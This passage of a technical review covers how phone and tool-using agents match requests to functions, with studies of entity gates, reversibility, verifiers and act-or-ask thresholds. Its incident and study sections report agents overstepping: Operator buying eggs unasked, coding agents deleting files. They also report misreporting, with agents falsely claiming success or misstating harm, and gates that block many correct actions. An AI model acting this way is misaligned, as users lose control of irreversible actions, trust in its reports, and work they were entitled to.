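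Because the check tests the value itself, it could catch an error that a general comparison of screens would miss. It also helps when the request is the same but the phone's state has changed. If a run recorded a tap that turned dark mode on, repeating the tap when dark mode is already on will turn it off. The agent therefore first checks whether the phone is already in the state the user wants.

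Bai, Zhang and Feng tested the system with five language models on four phones, using 100 to 110 tasks in everyday apps. An observer beside the phone judged the outcomes. When a requested value had changed, replay alone succeeded in 44% to 54% of cases and the full system in 93% to 98%. (The paper also lists scores of 41% to 53% "with replay", but these are the two rates multiplied together and not a measured result.)

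The result for replay alone is much higher than the 9.1% in the DeltaReplay test, even though an agent that enters the old value should nearly always fail. Perhaps the stored procedures were less rigid than a verbatim recording. Unlike replay alone, the full system could also hand difficult steps to a language model, so some of the improvement may not come from rewriting values.

The tests varied amounts, times, the wording of requests and the state of the phone. None separately tested replacing one contact, product or place with another, although Bai, Zhang and Feng list this as a distinct problem. Amounts are easier to handle because the request contains the value, such as "15 minutes", whereas a name like "Alex" could refer to several people.

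### Which Alex?

A function that sends a message needs a phone number or an address, but a request like "text Alex" gives only a name. Entity binding is the step that links a name or description in the request to one particular thing, such as an entry in the user's contacts. A recorded run captures this step only as a tap. If the user has since met a second Alex, "text Alex" is now ambiguous, but the recording still leads to the first one.

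In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured this kind of error separately from the choice of function. They wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Five language models attempted each task with six methods, for 300 runs per method. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that told them to act at once, they acted on the wrong person, event or document in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

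These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. When the models acted directly, they made no errors on unambiguous tasks or on those with similar documents or similar customer accounts. When people or things shared a name, the models chose the wrong one 20% of the time. They were wrong every time on two other groups of tasks. In one, the right calendar event depended on timing or context. In the other, the request did not contain enough information to identify a single target, so the researchers counted any action as an error. Going by the published percentages, these two groups account for 13 of the 60 tasks but 65 of the 78 errors. The calendar tasks may have been unclear, since all five models failed every one of them.

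To prevent such errors, Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between choosing a tool and running it. The gate lists what the tool needs, such as a recipient, and collects every plausible candidate. It gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1 and lets the agent act only if the best candidate, *e*₁, passes two tests against the runner-up, *e*₂:

$$s(e_1) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s(e_1) - s(e_2) > \delta$$

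Here τ is the minimum score and δ is the minimum lead. Suppose τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.1. If Alex Chen scores 0.81 and Alex Kumar scores 0.78, the best score is high enough but the lead is too small. The agent then asks which Alex the user means, ideally giving a detail that tells them apart, such as where each works. The lead test resembles Hassil's rule for commands with two close interpretations, except that it compares people or things instead of actions.

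The gate stopped every wrong action in the test, but it stopped many right ones too. Converted from percentages to runs, the results were:

| Outcome | Acting at once | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the right target | 222 | 95 |
| Acted on the wrong target | 78 | 0 |
| Asked or declined | 0 | 205 |

The gate stopped 205 runs, preventing 78 errors and 127 correct actions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that it never asked unnecessarily, but their measure counts only tasks with a single plausible target. Only 25 of the stopped runs required a question to identify the target. In the other 180, the request and the available records were enough, although the models would have got 53 of these wrong if they had acted at once.

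A stricter version of the gate also required evidence for each choice. No wrong actions remained for it to prevent, and it reduced the number of correct actions from 95 to 78. This evidence could still help a user find out later why a message went to a particular Alex.

The gate had an advantage in the comparison because the models that acted at once could not ask questions. An ordinary assistant allowed to ask might avoid some of the same errors with fewer interruptions. The researchers also implemented the gate by instructing the language models, without a separately calibrated scoring model, so the test provides no values of τ and δ that a phone maker could adopt.

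Better scores might recover most of the lost actions. If recent messages or the calendar raised Alex Chen's score to 0.95 and lowered Alex Kumar's to 0.40, the agent could act without asking the user or loosening the rule.

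## What happens when the wrong action cannot be undone?

The damage from a wrong match depends on how soon the user notices it and what they can still reverse by then. An agent that switches on the wrong lamp may have made the same mistake as one that texts the wrong Alex, but the user can switch the lamp off again.

### Why users may not notice

A wrong match produces no error message, because the call is well formed and every step succeeds. If the agent places a grocery order instead of cancelling one and then says "Done", the user has good reason to think the first order is cancelled. Meanwhile, two deliveries are on the way, and the time to cancel them is running out.

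Someone who orders by hand sees the search results, the cart and the total, and can stop at any of them. Tzachristas's grocery function runs from the search to the order without showing any of these. *CORA* (2026), a study of safeguards for phone agents, instructs a judging model to block the final tap that confirms a payment or an irreversible deletion. A function made of API calls has no such tap, so a designer who wants a pause before the payment has to build one in.

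Some actions have no visible effect at first, so the user may not notice a mistake. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 12 experts at a large technology company to identify the effects an agent's actions in phone apps can have. In one of their examples, a user tries to turn off a garden watering system by phone, the command fails, and the user may not find out until the water bill arrives. One participant had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and did not notice straight away, though it affected her learning for a long time.

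Visible errors get attention sooner. When Gemini stopped making calls for some Android Auto users in 2026, they complained and Google released a fix, according to TechRadar's *'The whole Gemini migration has been a dumpster fire'*.

### How far an action can be undone

Actions fall roughly into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Free to undo | The agent turns up the volume | Turn it down |
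| Undoable for a time | It places an order that the shop has not yet dispatched, or sends a message in an app that allows two minutes to retract it | Notice in time |
| Undoable at a cost | It places an order that has already shipped | Send the goods back |
| Not undoable | It sends a message that someone has read, or calls the emergency services | Explain or apologise |

An action can become harder to undo without the user knowing. A grocery order is easy to cancel at first, harder once it has shipped, and may end up impossible to undo, since few shops would take back yogurts. Zhang and colleagues call this "multi-stage complexity". They also note that reversed actions can leave traces. Cancelling an order may still produce confirmation emails, and a shared document keeps a history of reverted edits.

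Time limits on undoing an action are a problem because users often discover a mistake through its effects. Sood (2026) reports in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* that Amazon's shopping assistant can handle over 100 tasks, such as skipping a subscription delivery or changing where a courier leaves a package. If it skipped the wrong delivery, the user could presumably restore it before the delivery date. But a user who didn't notice the change would probably find out only when the package failed to arrive.

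### Where the published classifications disagree

Zhang and colleagues divide actions into five classes of reversibility. The user can undo some in one step, some in several steps, some only within a time limit, and some more or less easily depending on the stage. The fifth class is "irreversible without external actions", and their example is a deleted account that customer service has to restore. So the scheme has no class for actions that nobody can undo.

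*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that can recover from mistakes in apps, divides actions into three classes: reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A compensatable action has a lasting effect that a second action can offset, as when the agent follows a mistaken notification with a message cancelling it. For a message that someone has already read, this class is a better description than Zhang and colleagues' time limit, because retracting the message won't make the recipient forget it. The design also forbids the agent from offering an "undo" that would not restore everything.

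Payments are harder to classify. *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. *SeerGuard* (2026), which predicts the consequences of an agent's next action, puts purchases and transfers in a financial category, separate from its category for data loss and "irreversible actions". The benchmark *MobileGym* (2026) puts large transfers and deletions in the same high-risk set of 14 tasks, along with registering an account, which is usually easy to reverse. "Payment" is probably too broad a category to be useful here, because a shop may refund a purchase, while a transfer to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

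People disagree about reversibility even when they use the same scheme. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 annotators and had two of them label each recorded action. The two chose the same one of five reversibility classes only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95.0% of the time on the action's overall impact, which had three levels: the agent may act alone, the user would want to confirm first, or the user would want to take over. Chance agreement is more likely with three options than with five, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone labelling a function library might therefore get more consistent answers by asking how much control users want than by asking how they would undo the action.

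In the 209 usable recordings the researchers collected themselves, annotators put 23.9% of actions at the highest level of impact and 49.3% at the middle level. These figures can't replace the 5% assumed in the estimate of errors per day, because the researchers asked participants to look for actions they would not want an agent to perform alone.

*MobileGrail* (2026), a small model that checks a phone agent's next action, judges the action by whether the user authorised it rather than whether it can be undone. It is instructed to allow a payment or deletion that the user's request covers, "however consequential", and to treat an unauthorised effect as unsafe. This suits wrong matches, since placing an order for someone who asked to cancel one is unauthorised whatever it costs. Reversibility is still needed to judge how bad the mistake is, and so how high a score the agent should require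 before it acts.

### Incidents with assistants

News reports describe several cases in which an assistant did something its user had not asked for, but few involve a wrong match.

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Siri called the emergency services when users asked it to charge the phone | Probably matching and parameters |
| January 2017 | Alexa devices reportedly tried to order dollhouses after a television broadcast | Mishearing (speech not meant for Alexa) |
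| May 2018 | Alexa sent a family's conversation to a contact | Mishearing |
| January 2023 | Siri called the emergency services during a boxing lesson | Mishearing (speech not meant for Siri) |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Operator bought eggs that the user had asked it to find | Wrong action by an agent that plans its own steps |
| January 2026 | Gemini texted an invented declaration to an acquaintance | Disputed |

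The 2018 case is the best documented because Amazon explained it step by step. A woman near Portland, Oregon, learned of it when one of her husband's employees phoned from Seattle to say he had received recordings from her house. According to Amazon's statement, printed in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018), the device mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and then interpreted what followed as a request to send a message. It played the prompt "To whom?" and interpreted the speech it picked up as a name in the contact list. It then played a prompt to confirm the name and interpreted further speech as "right".

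Alexa had a confirmation step, but the family apparently did not know it was asking them anything. The matching seems to have worked, since "send message" should send a message. Amazon called the case very rare and said it was considering ways to make such cases even rarer.

The dollhouse orders are less certain. A San Diego news presenter repeated the words of a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers complained that their devices had responded. The station said that devices had placed orders (Fortune, 2017). Amazon replied that a purchase also needed a spoken "yes", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Snopes (2017) found no confirmation that any orders had followed the broadcast. Voice purchasing was on by default, but Amazon offered free returns on accidental orders of physical goods, as Gizmodo reported. A buyer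 would therefore mainly have lost time.

Siri's emergency calls in 2015 come closest to a wrong match. When users said "charge my phone 100%", Siri called the emergency services. TIME's *Telling Siri This Command Calls 9-1-1* suggested that Siri was responding to keywords, because "Phone 100" had the same effect and 100 is an emergency number in India. On this reading, Siri treated "phone" as a verb and the percentage as a number to dial. Siri had no way to charge a phone, so this was an out-of-library request. It ran the wrong function with a parameter the user never meant to give.

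*Asking Siri to charge phone prompts iPhone to call the emergency services*, in The Independent, reports that users had five seconds to end the call. Within about a day, Siri was answering that it couldn't help with the request. Snopes notes that Apple made the change without comment, so the explanation for the error comes from journalists, and it involves keywords rather than embeddings.

In the 2023 case, a Sydney boxing instructor's mitts apparently pressed the button on his watch that wakes Siri. He then called out the punch combination "1-1-2", and 112 is an emergency number in Australia. Hetzner (2023), in *Police raided a gym after Apple’s Siri misheard a personal trainer’s words*, reports that about 15 officers and several ambulances came. Emergency numbers from abroad add to the risk. In the United States, saying "108", another Indian emergency number, to Siri dialled 911 (Reisinger,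 2017). Apple may have intended this to help travellers, but it also lets more short numbers start an emergency call.

False emergency calls also harm people who have never used the assistant. When Apple's crash detection made many such calls, a dispatcher warned that they could desensitise staff and take resources from real emergencies, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The devices' sensors triggered those calls, not a misunderstood request.

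Agents that plan their own steps have made costly mistakes too. In February 2025, Geoffrey A. Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought the eggs, for $31.43 according to the AI Incident Database, when it should have asked for confirmation first. According to a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it sometimes skipped confirmations. Operator didn't choose from a function library, but an agent with separate functions for finding and ordering groceries could easily confuse the two.

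The Gemini case is a dispute about whether the user agreed to send a message. According to Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That*, a user was discussing an imaginary illegal entry into China when Gemini offered to send a "declaration" about it to an acquaintance. The user says they replied "Why would you send that?" and Gemini sent it at once. Google answered that the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen. By the user's account, they had not asked for a message before Gemini offered to send one, so mishearing and wrong parameters are unlikely causes. Other users then reported similar experiences, though these are also claims from social media.

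No harmful action has been publicly traced to embedding-based matching, and none of these incidents involves Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa. This lack of cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because users see only the result, companies seldom publish match scores, and minor errors such as playing the wrong song do not make the news. The incidents do show that a single misunderstanding can get past a confirmation step and affect other people before the user knows about it.

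### 290 reports of damaged files

The largest collection of agent mistakes comes from programming. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without demonstrated harm.

The language model was a cause in 168 reports. Its most common failure, in 130 of them, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. Zhong and colleagues divide these into three overlapping groups:

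- In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal. One agent deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them.
- In 50, it went too far. One agent was supposed to delete only files that it had created, but deleted all the project's code.
- In 27, it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

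Deleting instead of archiving resembles choosing the wrong function, and the "~" case resembles passing the wrong parameter. However, these agents write their own commands, which an agent limited to stored functions can't do. Zhong and colleagues also found 218 reports involving failures in the surrounding program, which runs the model's commands and should block dangerous ones. Fewer reports involved the model.

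In reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% made false statements about it. In reports that described the chances of recovery, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data or other irreversible harm.

These percentages describe the reports, not agents in general. An error rate can't be calculated from the study because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Serious losses are probably overrepresented, because people who restore a file with one command have little reason to write about it. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, so the users were likely better than average at finding the damage. Among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the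 mistake at once, but people who never notice a mistake can't report it. The sample is still good evidence that these kinds of failure happen and that some are permanent.

Zhong and colleagues propose making more actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and repaired it in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. A phone could similarly hold an outgoing message or order for a short time. It could not hold an emergency call for long, because a delay may do more harm than a mistake.

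### False reports of success

An agent can make a mistake harder to find by reporting success. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests language models on 300 conversations with a set of 86 functions, some of which return errors or irrelevant information, as real services do. In one conversation, the user asked the agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The function for reading messages failed and returned a hint that only recent history was available. The agent should have requested fewer messages, but it opened the contacts, picked John Hill because he was listed first, sent him a greeting and reported that the message "was delivered successfully".

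In another conversation, the user wanted to play something on the bedroom television, but the agent couldn't load the list of devices. It guessed device numbers one after another when it should have reported the fault. None of the guesses worked. If one had, it could have started playback in another room, and the researchers warn that such guessing could even reach other people's devices.

Both are single examples, and the study does not measure how often agents claim a false success. It scores how well seven models handle errors, from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.72 when a service had failed completely but only 2.77 when a workaround was available, as with the message history. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

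An agent that runs stored functions can mislead the user without making anything up. If it runs the wrong function and then reports "Done", the function did run, but the user's request was not carried out.

An agent can also make the opposite error and report failure after an action succeeds. PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion* describes how Gemini sometimes displays "Action failed" after setting an alarm correctly, because it stops waiting before the Clock app confirms. A user who repeats the request may get a second alarm, which is harmless, but the same false error message after a grocery order could lead the user to pay twice.

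A report that names the action and its details makes mistakes easier to catch. The agent that texted John Hill mentioned his name, so the user could tell at once that something was wrong. If the grocery agent said "I've ordered six yogurts" instead of "Done", the user who wanted to cancel would have a chance to stop the order before it left the shop.

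## Can another selector or a second check prevent wrong matches?

A clear report helps the user catch a wrong match only after the agent has acted. To prevent the mistake, a designer can replace the similarity search with a model trained to choose functions, or keep the search and check its choice before anything runs. Trained models choose well among functions from their training, but many still call a function when none fits. A second check catches some of these errors but blocks some correct actions.

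### One token per function

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To call `ORDER_GROCERIES`, a model normally reads a list of functions and writes the chosen name in several tokens, any of which can be wrong. *Octopus v2* (2024) describes a model that has a separate token for each function and learns from examples what each token means. It chooses a function by predicting one token, then writes the parameters.

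The model gives each token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Octopus picks the function token with the highest probability, but a high probability only shows that one function suits the request better than the others. If a library has three functions, scores of 8, 5 and 5 give the first one a probability of 91% among the three. Scores of 2, −1 and −1 also give it 91%, even if the scores are low because no function fits the request.

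The Octopus model has 2 billion parameters (numbers learned in training). It was right on 99.5% of requests for 20 Android functions, including calls, alarms and door locks. GPT-4 was right on 98.6%, and a version of Llama-7B that chose from the five functions with the closest embeddings was right on 68.1%. Octopus took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds per function call on an ordinary Android phone.

Octopus's lead over GPT-4 means little. The exact percentages fit a test of 210 requests, on which Octopus made one error and GPT-4 made three. Google's Gemini also generated the training and test requests, so the test wording probably resembled the training wording. The training data included irrelevant requests, but the paper gives no separate score for requests that no function can fulfil.

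Each new function needs a new token and more training. Generating 1,000 examples for one function cost about two cents, and 100 examples per function still gave 98.1% accuracy. Even so, the method suits a manufacturer's fixed library better than it suits Tzachristas's design, where users add functions in conversation. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) warns that such methods work poorly with new tools and may make calls at the wrong time.

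### FunctionGemma

Google's FunctionGemma, released in December 2025, reads the available functions from its prompt, so a developer can add a function without creating a token for it. The model has only 270 million parameters, and its phone version takes up 288 MB. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) describes a demo that runs offline on Android phones and iPhones and can turn on the flashlight or create a calendar event.

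Google expects developers to train FunctionGemma further for their own functions. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma model card* reports 58% accuracy on Mobile Actions, a set of requests for seven phone functions, before this training and 85% after it. A larger model did no better on these requests. *SimpleTool* (2026) reports 86.2% for a specially trained model with half a billion parameters and 83.7% for Qwen3-4B, which is eight times larger.

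Extra training for some functions can also make a model worse at others. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* tested Google's specialised version of the model on its original seven functions and on fifteen kinds of request it had not been trained for. That version scored 90.3% on the original functions but only 17.2% on the new requests, compared with 29.3% for the unspecialised model. The researchers suspect that it confidently makes familiar calls, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings, instead of the right ones. Training on both sets gave 82.3% on the original functions and 76.5% on the new ones.

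The version trained only on the new functions scored 76.5% on them under exact-match scoring and 100% when the researchers excused missing optional parameters. However, the text of an SMS is an optional parameter in this library, so a call that left out the message could still pass under the relaxed rule.

Training can also teach a model to separate two similar functions. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) describes a company assistant that can search internal documents or the web. Before training, it sometimes chose the wrong search, or offered to discuss a policy instead of looking it up. After training, it searched the company's documents when asked about an internal process, but Ji gives no accuracy figures.

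### When no function fits

Most of the tests above contain only requests that some function can fulfil. Others measure how often a small model makes a call when it should make none:

| Model | Calls made when no function fits |
|---|---|
| FunctionGemma (270 million parameters) | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% |
| A 2.6-billion-parameter model, before training on tool calls | 38% |
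| The same model, after training on tool calls | 69% |

The FunctionGemma figure is from Google DeepMind's model card. FunctionGemma also makes no call on about 39% of requests that need one, so it does not distinguish very well between requests that need a call and those that don't.

The next three rows are from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Llama and Mistral had almost the same accuracy when a function fit the request (55.5% and 54.5%), but Mistral made more than twice as many unwanted calls.

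The last two rows are from *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026), which describes a model adapted for Tajik, but the figures are for English requests. The developers kept only training conversations that contained at least one function call, which removed more than 15,000 examples of a model answering without a call. They think this caused the increase but have not retrained the model to test this. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 29 requests, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

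One remedy is to look inside the model for signs that no stored function fits the request. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has only a body-mass calculator and is asked about the area of a triangle. The model calls the calculator anyway and enters the triangle's height as a person's height. Its uncertainty is low enough that a confidence threshold would let the call through.

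T-Lens uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the request inside the network. It contrasts words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" with their opposites to find a direction in this space that stands for a poor fit. For each proposed call, it adds up three standardised scores:

$$s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)$$

Here *u* measures how strongly the hidden state signals uncertainty, *a* measures how strongly it signals that the tools don't apply, and *e* measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens it generates. T-Lens withholds the call if *s* is above a threshold.

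With the threshold set to block 5% of the calls users needed, T-Lens stopped 52% of the inappropriate calls, compared with 35% for *e* alone. These figures are averages over 14 configurations of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On two other benchmarks, T-Lens stopped 55% and 17%. The method needs no examples of inappropriate calls, which suits a phone, but it often lets about half of them through. It also doesn't check whether each call's parameters are right.

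Another remedy is to decide whether any function fits the request before choosing one. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* tests this on 600 Korean and English requests, of which 150 need a server because none of the 70 local actions can fulfil them. A keyword search alone sent 134 of the 150 to a local action, while a router with a separate gate that makes this decision first sent 12. With the gate, the number of unwanted calls that change something also fell from 269 to 43.

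Embeddings mattered more for the gate than for the search. The keyword search chose the right action 98.8% of the time when a request used words close to the action's description, but 51.2% of the time for paraphrases. Its scores were also a poor guide for the gate, which checks whether the library has an action for the request. Embeddings were better at this for paraphrased requests. The study's author wrote the test requests, so the exact rates may not hold for real users.

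### A verifier between the search and the action

A verifier is a second model or rule that judges a proposed match before the agent uses it. The largest test of one, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* by Xin and Aly, deals with reused answers, not actions. It covers about 210,000 requests, of which 60,000 are chatbot prompts and 150,000 are search queries. For each request, the cache finds the most similar earlier one and acts on the similarity score:

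| Similarity | What the cache does |
|---|---|
| 0.97 or more | Accepts the match and reuses the old answer |
| From 0.80 to just under 0.97 | Asks the verifier |
| Below 0.80 | Rejects the match and gets a new answer from a language model |

Xin and Aly also tried raising the lower limit, up to 0.95. The verifier is a small model that takes the new request and the old answer as one input, so it can use their original words, not only their embeddings.

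The study's error rate is the number of wrong answers served divided by all requests, including those for which the cache reused nothing. With a fixed threshold of 0.80 and no verifier, the error rate was 11.4% for chatbot prompts and 34.3% for search queries. About 40% of the answers that the cache reused for search queries were wrong.

To compare verifiers fairly, Xin and Aly measured how many more requests the cache could answer than a fixed threshold with the same error rate. They added a third dataset of 60,000 questions from the website Quora. The table gives the change in percentage points:

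| Verifier | Chatbot prompts | Search queries | Quora questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (best setting) | +20.6 | +27.9 | +11.3 |
| Off the shelf (range over six settings) | +0.9 to +3.1 | −1.7 to 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.0 |
| Trained on the same kind of request (best of six settings) | +6.9 | +2.3 | +0.9 |

The first row is a theoretical limit that assumes a verifier with access to the right answers. The off-the-shelf verifier achieved little of this gain and made results worse on search queries, because it was less accurate on uncertain matches than the similarity score. Of the 5% of uncertain matches that the verifier ranked highest, 67.5% were correct, compared with 73.2% of the top 5% ranked by similarity alone. Two larger off-the-shelf models were no better. The trained verifier beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings, though by much less than a perfect verifier would.

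A verifier of this size is fast enough for an assistant. It took about 33 milliseconds on a small server without a graphics processor. Since only uncertain matches need checking, it added 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request.

A simpler rule, which rejects a match if the two requests have different main verbs, gave mixed results. It can't distinguish "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". The verifier was also less accurate on the matches that passed the rule. Xin and Aly treat this as a drawback of the rule, but the rule had already removed many of the easy cases, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that using it lets more errors through overall. The rule could still be worthwhile for an agent because it rejects a match when "cancel" is the main verb of only one request.

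### Wrong labels and changing requests

The absolute error rates are too high because some of the labels are wrong. The datasets count a reused answer as correct only if both requests belong to the same predefined group, and some groups separate requests that differ only in word order. One annotator checked a sample without seeing the labels. From this, Xin and Aly estimate that 81% to 88% of the "errors" with a similarity of at least 0.97 were in fact acceptable answers. Labels for the uncertain matches were better, but still often wrong for search queries. A rough correction based on these checks lowers the 11% and 34% to about 7% and 22%. The comparisons at equal error rates barely change, because both methods accept the same very similar matches. (Xin also sells a verification service that uses these methods.)

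On search queries, training made the verifier worse when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples. Training also stopped helping when more than about 30% of the labels were wrong.

A larger problem is that training made the verifier worse on customer-support messages sent to the telecoms company Comcast on Twitter. The measure is the probability that the verifier scores a random correct match above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Training lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68 on 3.5 years of these messages. Training on older Twitter messages to Amazon raised it from 0.67 to 0.72 on newer ones.

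Xin and Aly attribute the damage to a change over time. The share of uncertain matches that were correct rose from 1.0% in the older Comcast messages to 5.2% in the newer ones. Some larger training sets made the result worse, and with 2,000 examples the verifier did worse than guessing. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change, but only about 60% of the way through the newer messages. The test raised no false alarm for Amazon.

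### From reused answers to actions

The three zones would work for stored functions too. The verifier would compare the request with the function's description and the proposed parameters, and the agent would run the function only if the verifier approved. The finding that a verifier has to suit its task probably applies here as well, since it agrees with the results for FunctionGemma and SetFit.

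A wrong match can do more harm in an agent than in a cache that only returns answers. Someone who asks how to pause a subscription and gets an answer about cancelling it can read the answer and ask again. If an agent cancels the subscription, the user finds out afterwards, if at all. An error rate that is acceptable for a cache may therefore be far too high for a function that sends or buys something.

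This matters most in the top zone, where the cache accepts matches without a check. Near-identical questions usually have the same answer, but a command can be nearly identical to its opposite. The negated sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.98, so it would have skipped the verifier. If a function's effects are hard to undo, an agent should send every match for it to the verifier, however high the score.

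A wrong rejection also does more harm on a phone without a connection than in a cache. When a cache rejects a match, it sends the request to a large language model, and the study assumes that the new answer is always right. The phone has no such model, so the agent must ask the user or leave the task undone.

Training data would also be scarce. If a person makes 50 requests a day and matches are uncertain as often as in the study, the agent would produce 13 to 29 uncertain matches a day. Even if the user labelled every one, collecting 1,000 examples would take 5 to 11 weeks. A manufacturer could pool examples from many users for common functions, but not for functions that people define themselves. Each new function also changes which matches are correct, so the verifier could become outdated, as happened with Comcast's messages.

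### Tracing a call back to the request

Provenance analysis, a method from databases and auditing, traces where a piece of information came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, apply it to an agent's proposed calls. Their verifier, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to make three checks in order and blocks the call at the first failure:

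1. **The tool.** The tool's documentation must fit the task. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel and the agent proposes to send him money, the call fails.
2. **The parameters.** Each value must follow from the request or from an earlier result. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month.
3. **The interpretation.** No other action may fit equally well. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it has to ask.

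The third check hides the proposed action from the model, because seeing it might bias the model toward approving it. The check blocks a call when more than one whole action is a good candidate, just as the gate for contacts with similar names does when more than one contact is.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler verifiers. One asks a language model directly whether the action is what the user wanted, and the other puts all three checks into a single prompt. On a benchmark of office tasks, 62 recorded runs contained a wrong action and 326 were successful. Converted from percentages to runs and averaged over eleven language models, the results were:

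| Verifier | Wrong runs let through (of 62) | Successful runs interrupted (of 326) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 20 | 102 |
| All checks in one prompt | 13 | 120 |
| Three separate checks (ProvenanceGuard) | 12 | 42 |

ProvenanceGuard let through fewer wrong runs than the direct question and interrupted fewer than half as many successful ones. Some of those 42 interruptions may have been justified, because the benchmark doesn't check whether a request was too vague to act on.

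A second set of 148 wrong runs consisted mostly of vague requests. The direct question missed 44.3% of these, and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 34 correct runs from the same source, unnecessary interruptions rose from 10.9% to 14.5%. The difference could be chance, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

The results are less encouraging for a device without a connection. The only model that She and colleagues ran locally, Qwen-3.5-9B, let through 33% of the wrong office runs with ProvenanceGuard and 36% with the direct question. ProvenanceGuard interrupted fewer successful runs, 15% compared with 38% for the direct question. Each case took 7.5 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a phone would probably take longer. That delay might be tolerable before a bank transfer, but hardly before switching on a lamp. ProvenanceGuard saves some time by not checking tools that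 only fetch information.

ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's plan. It checks the tool against the agent's stated current step, so a wrong call can look justified if the agent has misunderstood the request. An agent that runs stored functions has no such plan. Its verifier could compare the function directly with the user's words, and would then detect that "cancel my grocery order" doesn't support placing one.

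The second check skips parameters that the agent writes itself, such as the text of an email, because their wording doesn't have to come from the request. ProvenanceGuard can therefore check whether an email is going to the right person, but not whether the message matches what the user meant.

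## When should the agent act, ask or decline?

A verifier can flag a match as doubtful, but the agent still has to decide whether to run the function, ask the user or decline. The best choice depends on how likely the match is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do, so a match that is good enough for playing a song may not be good enough for placing an order.

### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that the match and its parameters are right. *Q* is the burden of interrupting the user with a question, *D* is the burden of leaving the task to the user, and *W* is the extra harm of a wrong action.

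| Choice | Cost if the match is right | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *D* + *W* | (1 − *p*)(*D* + *W*) |
| Ask | *Q* | *Q* + *D* | *Q* + (1 − *p*)*D* |
| Decline | *D* | *D* | *D* |

A wrong action costs *D* as well as *W* because the user still has to do the original task. The row for asking assumes that the user always answers correctly. Comparing the expected costs gives two thresholds:

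$$\text{ask rather than decline if } p > \frac{Q}{D}, \qquad \text{act rather than ask if } p > 1 - \frac{Q}{W}$$

Suppose a question costs 1 and doing the task by hand costs 5. With made-up values for *W*, the rule gives:

| Function | *W* | Decline if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Act if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 1 | below 0.17 | never | above 0.17 |
| Play a song | 2 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
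| Send a message | 20 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| Place an order | 100 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Switching on the wrong lamp is no worse than asking a question, so the agent should just try. At a *p* of 0.9, playing the song has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 1.5 for asking, so the agent should play it. Placing the order has an expected loss of 10.5, compared with the same 1.5 for asking, so asking is better than ordering.

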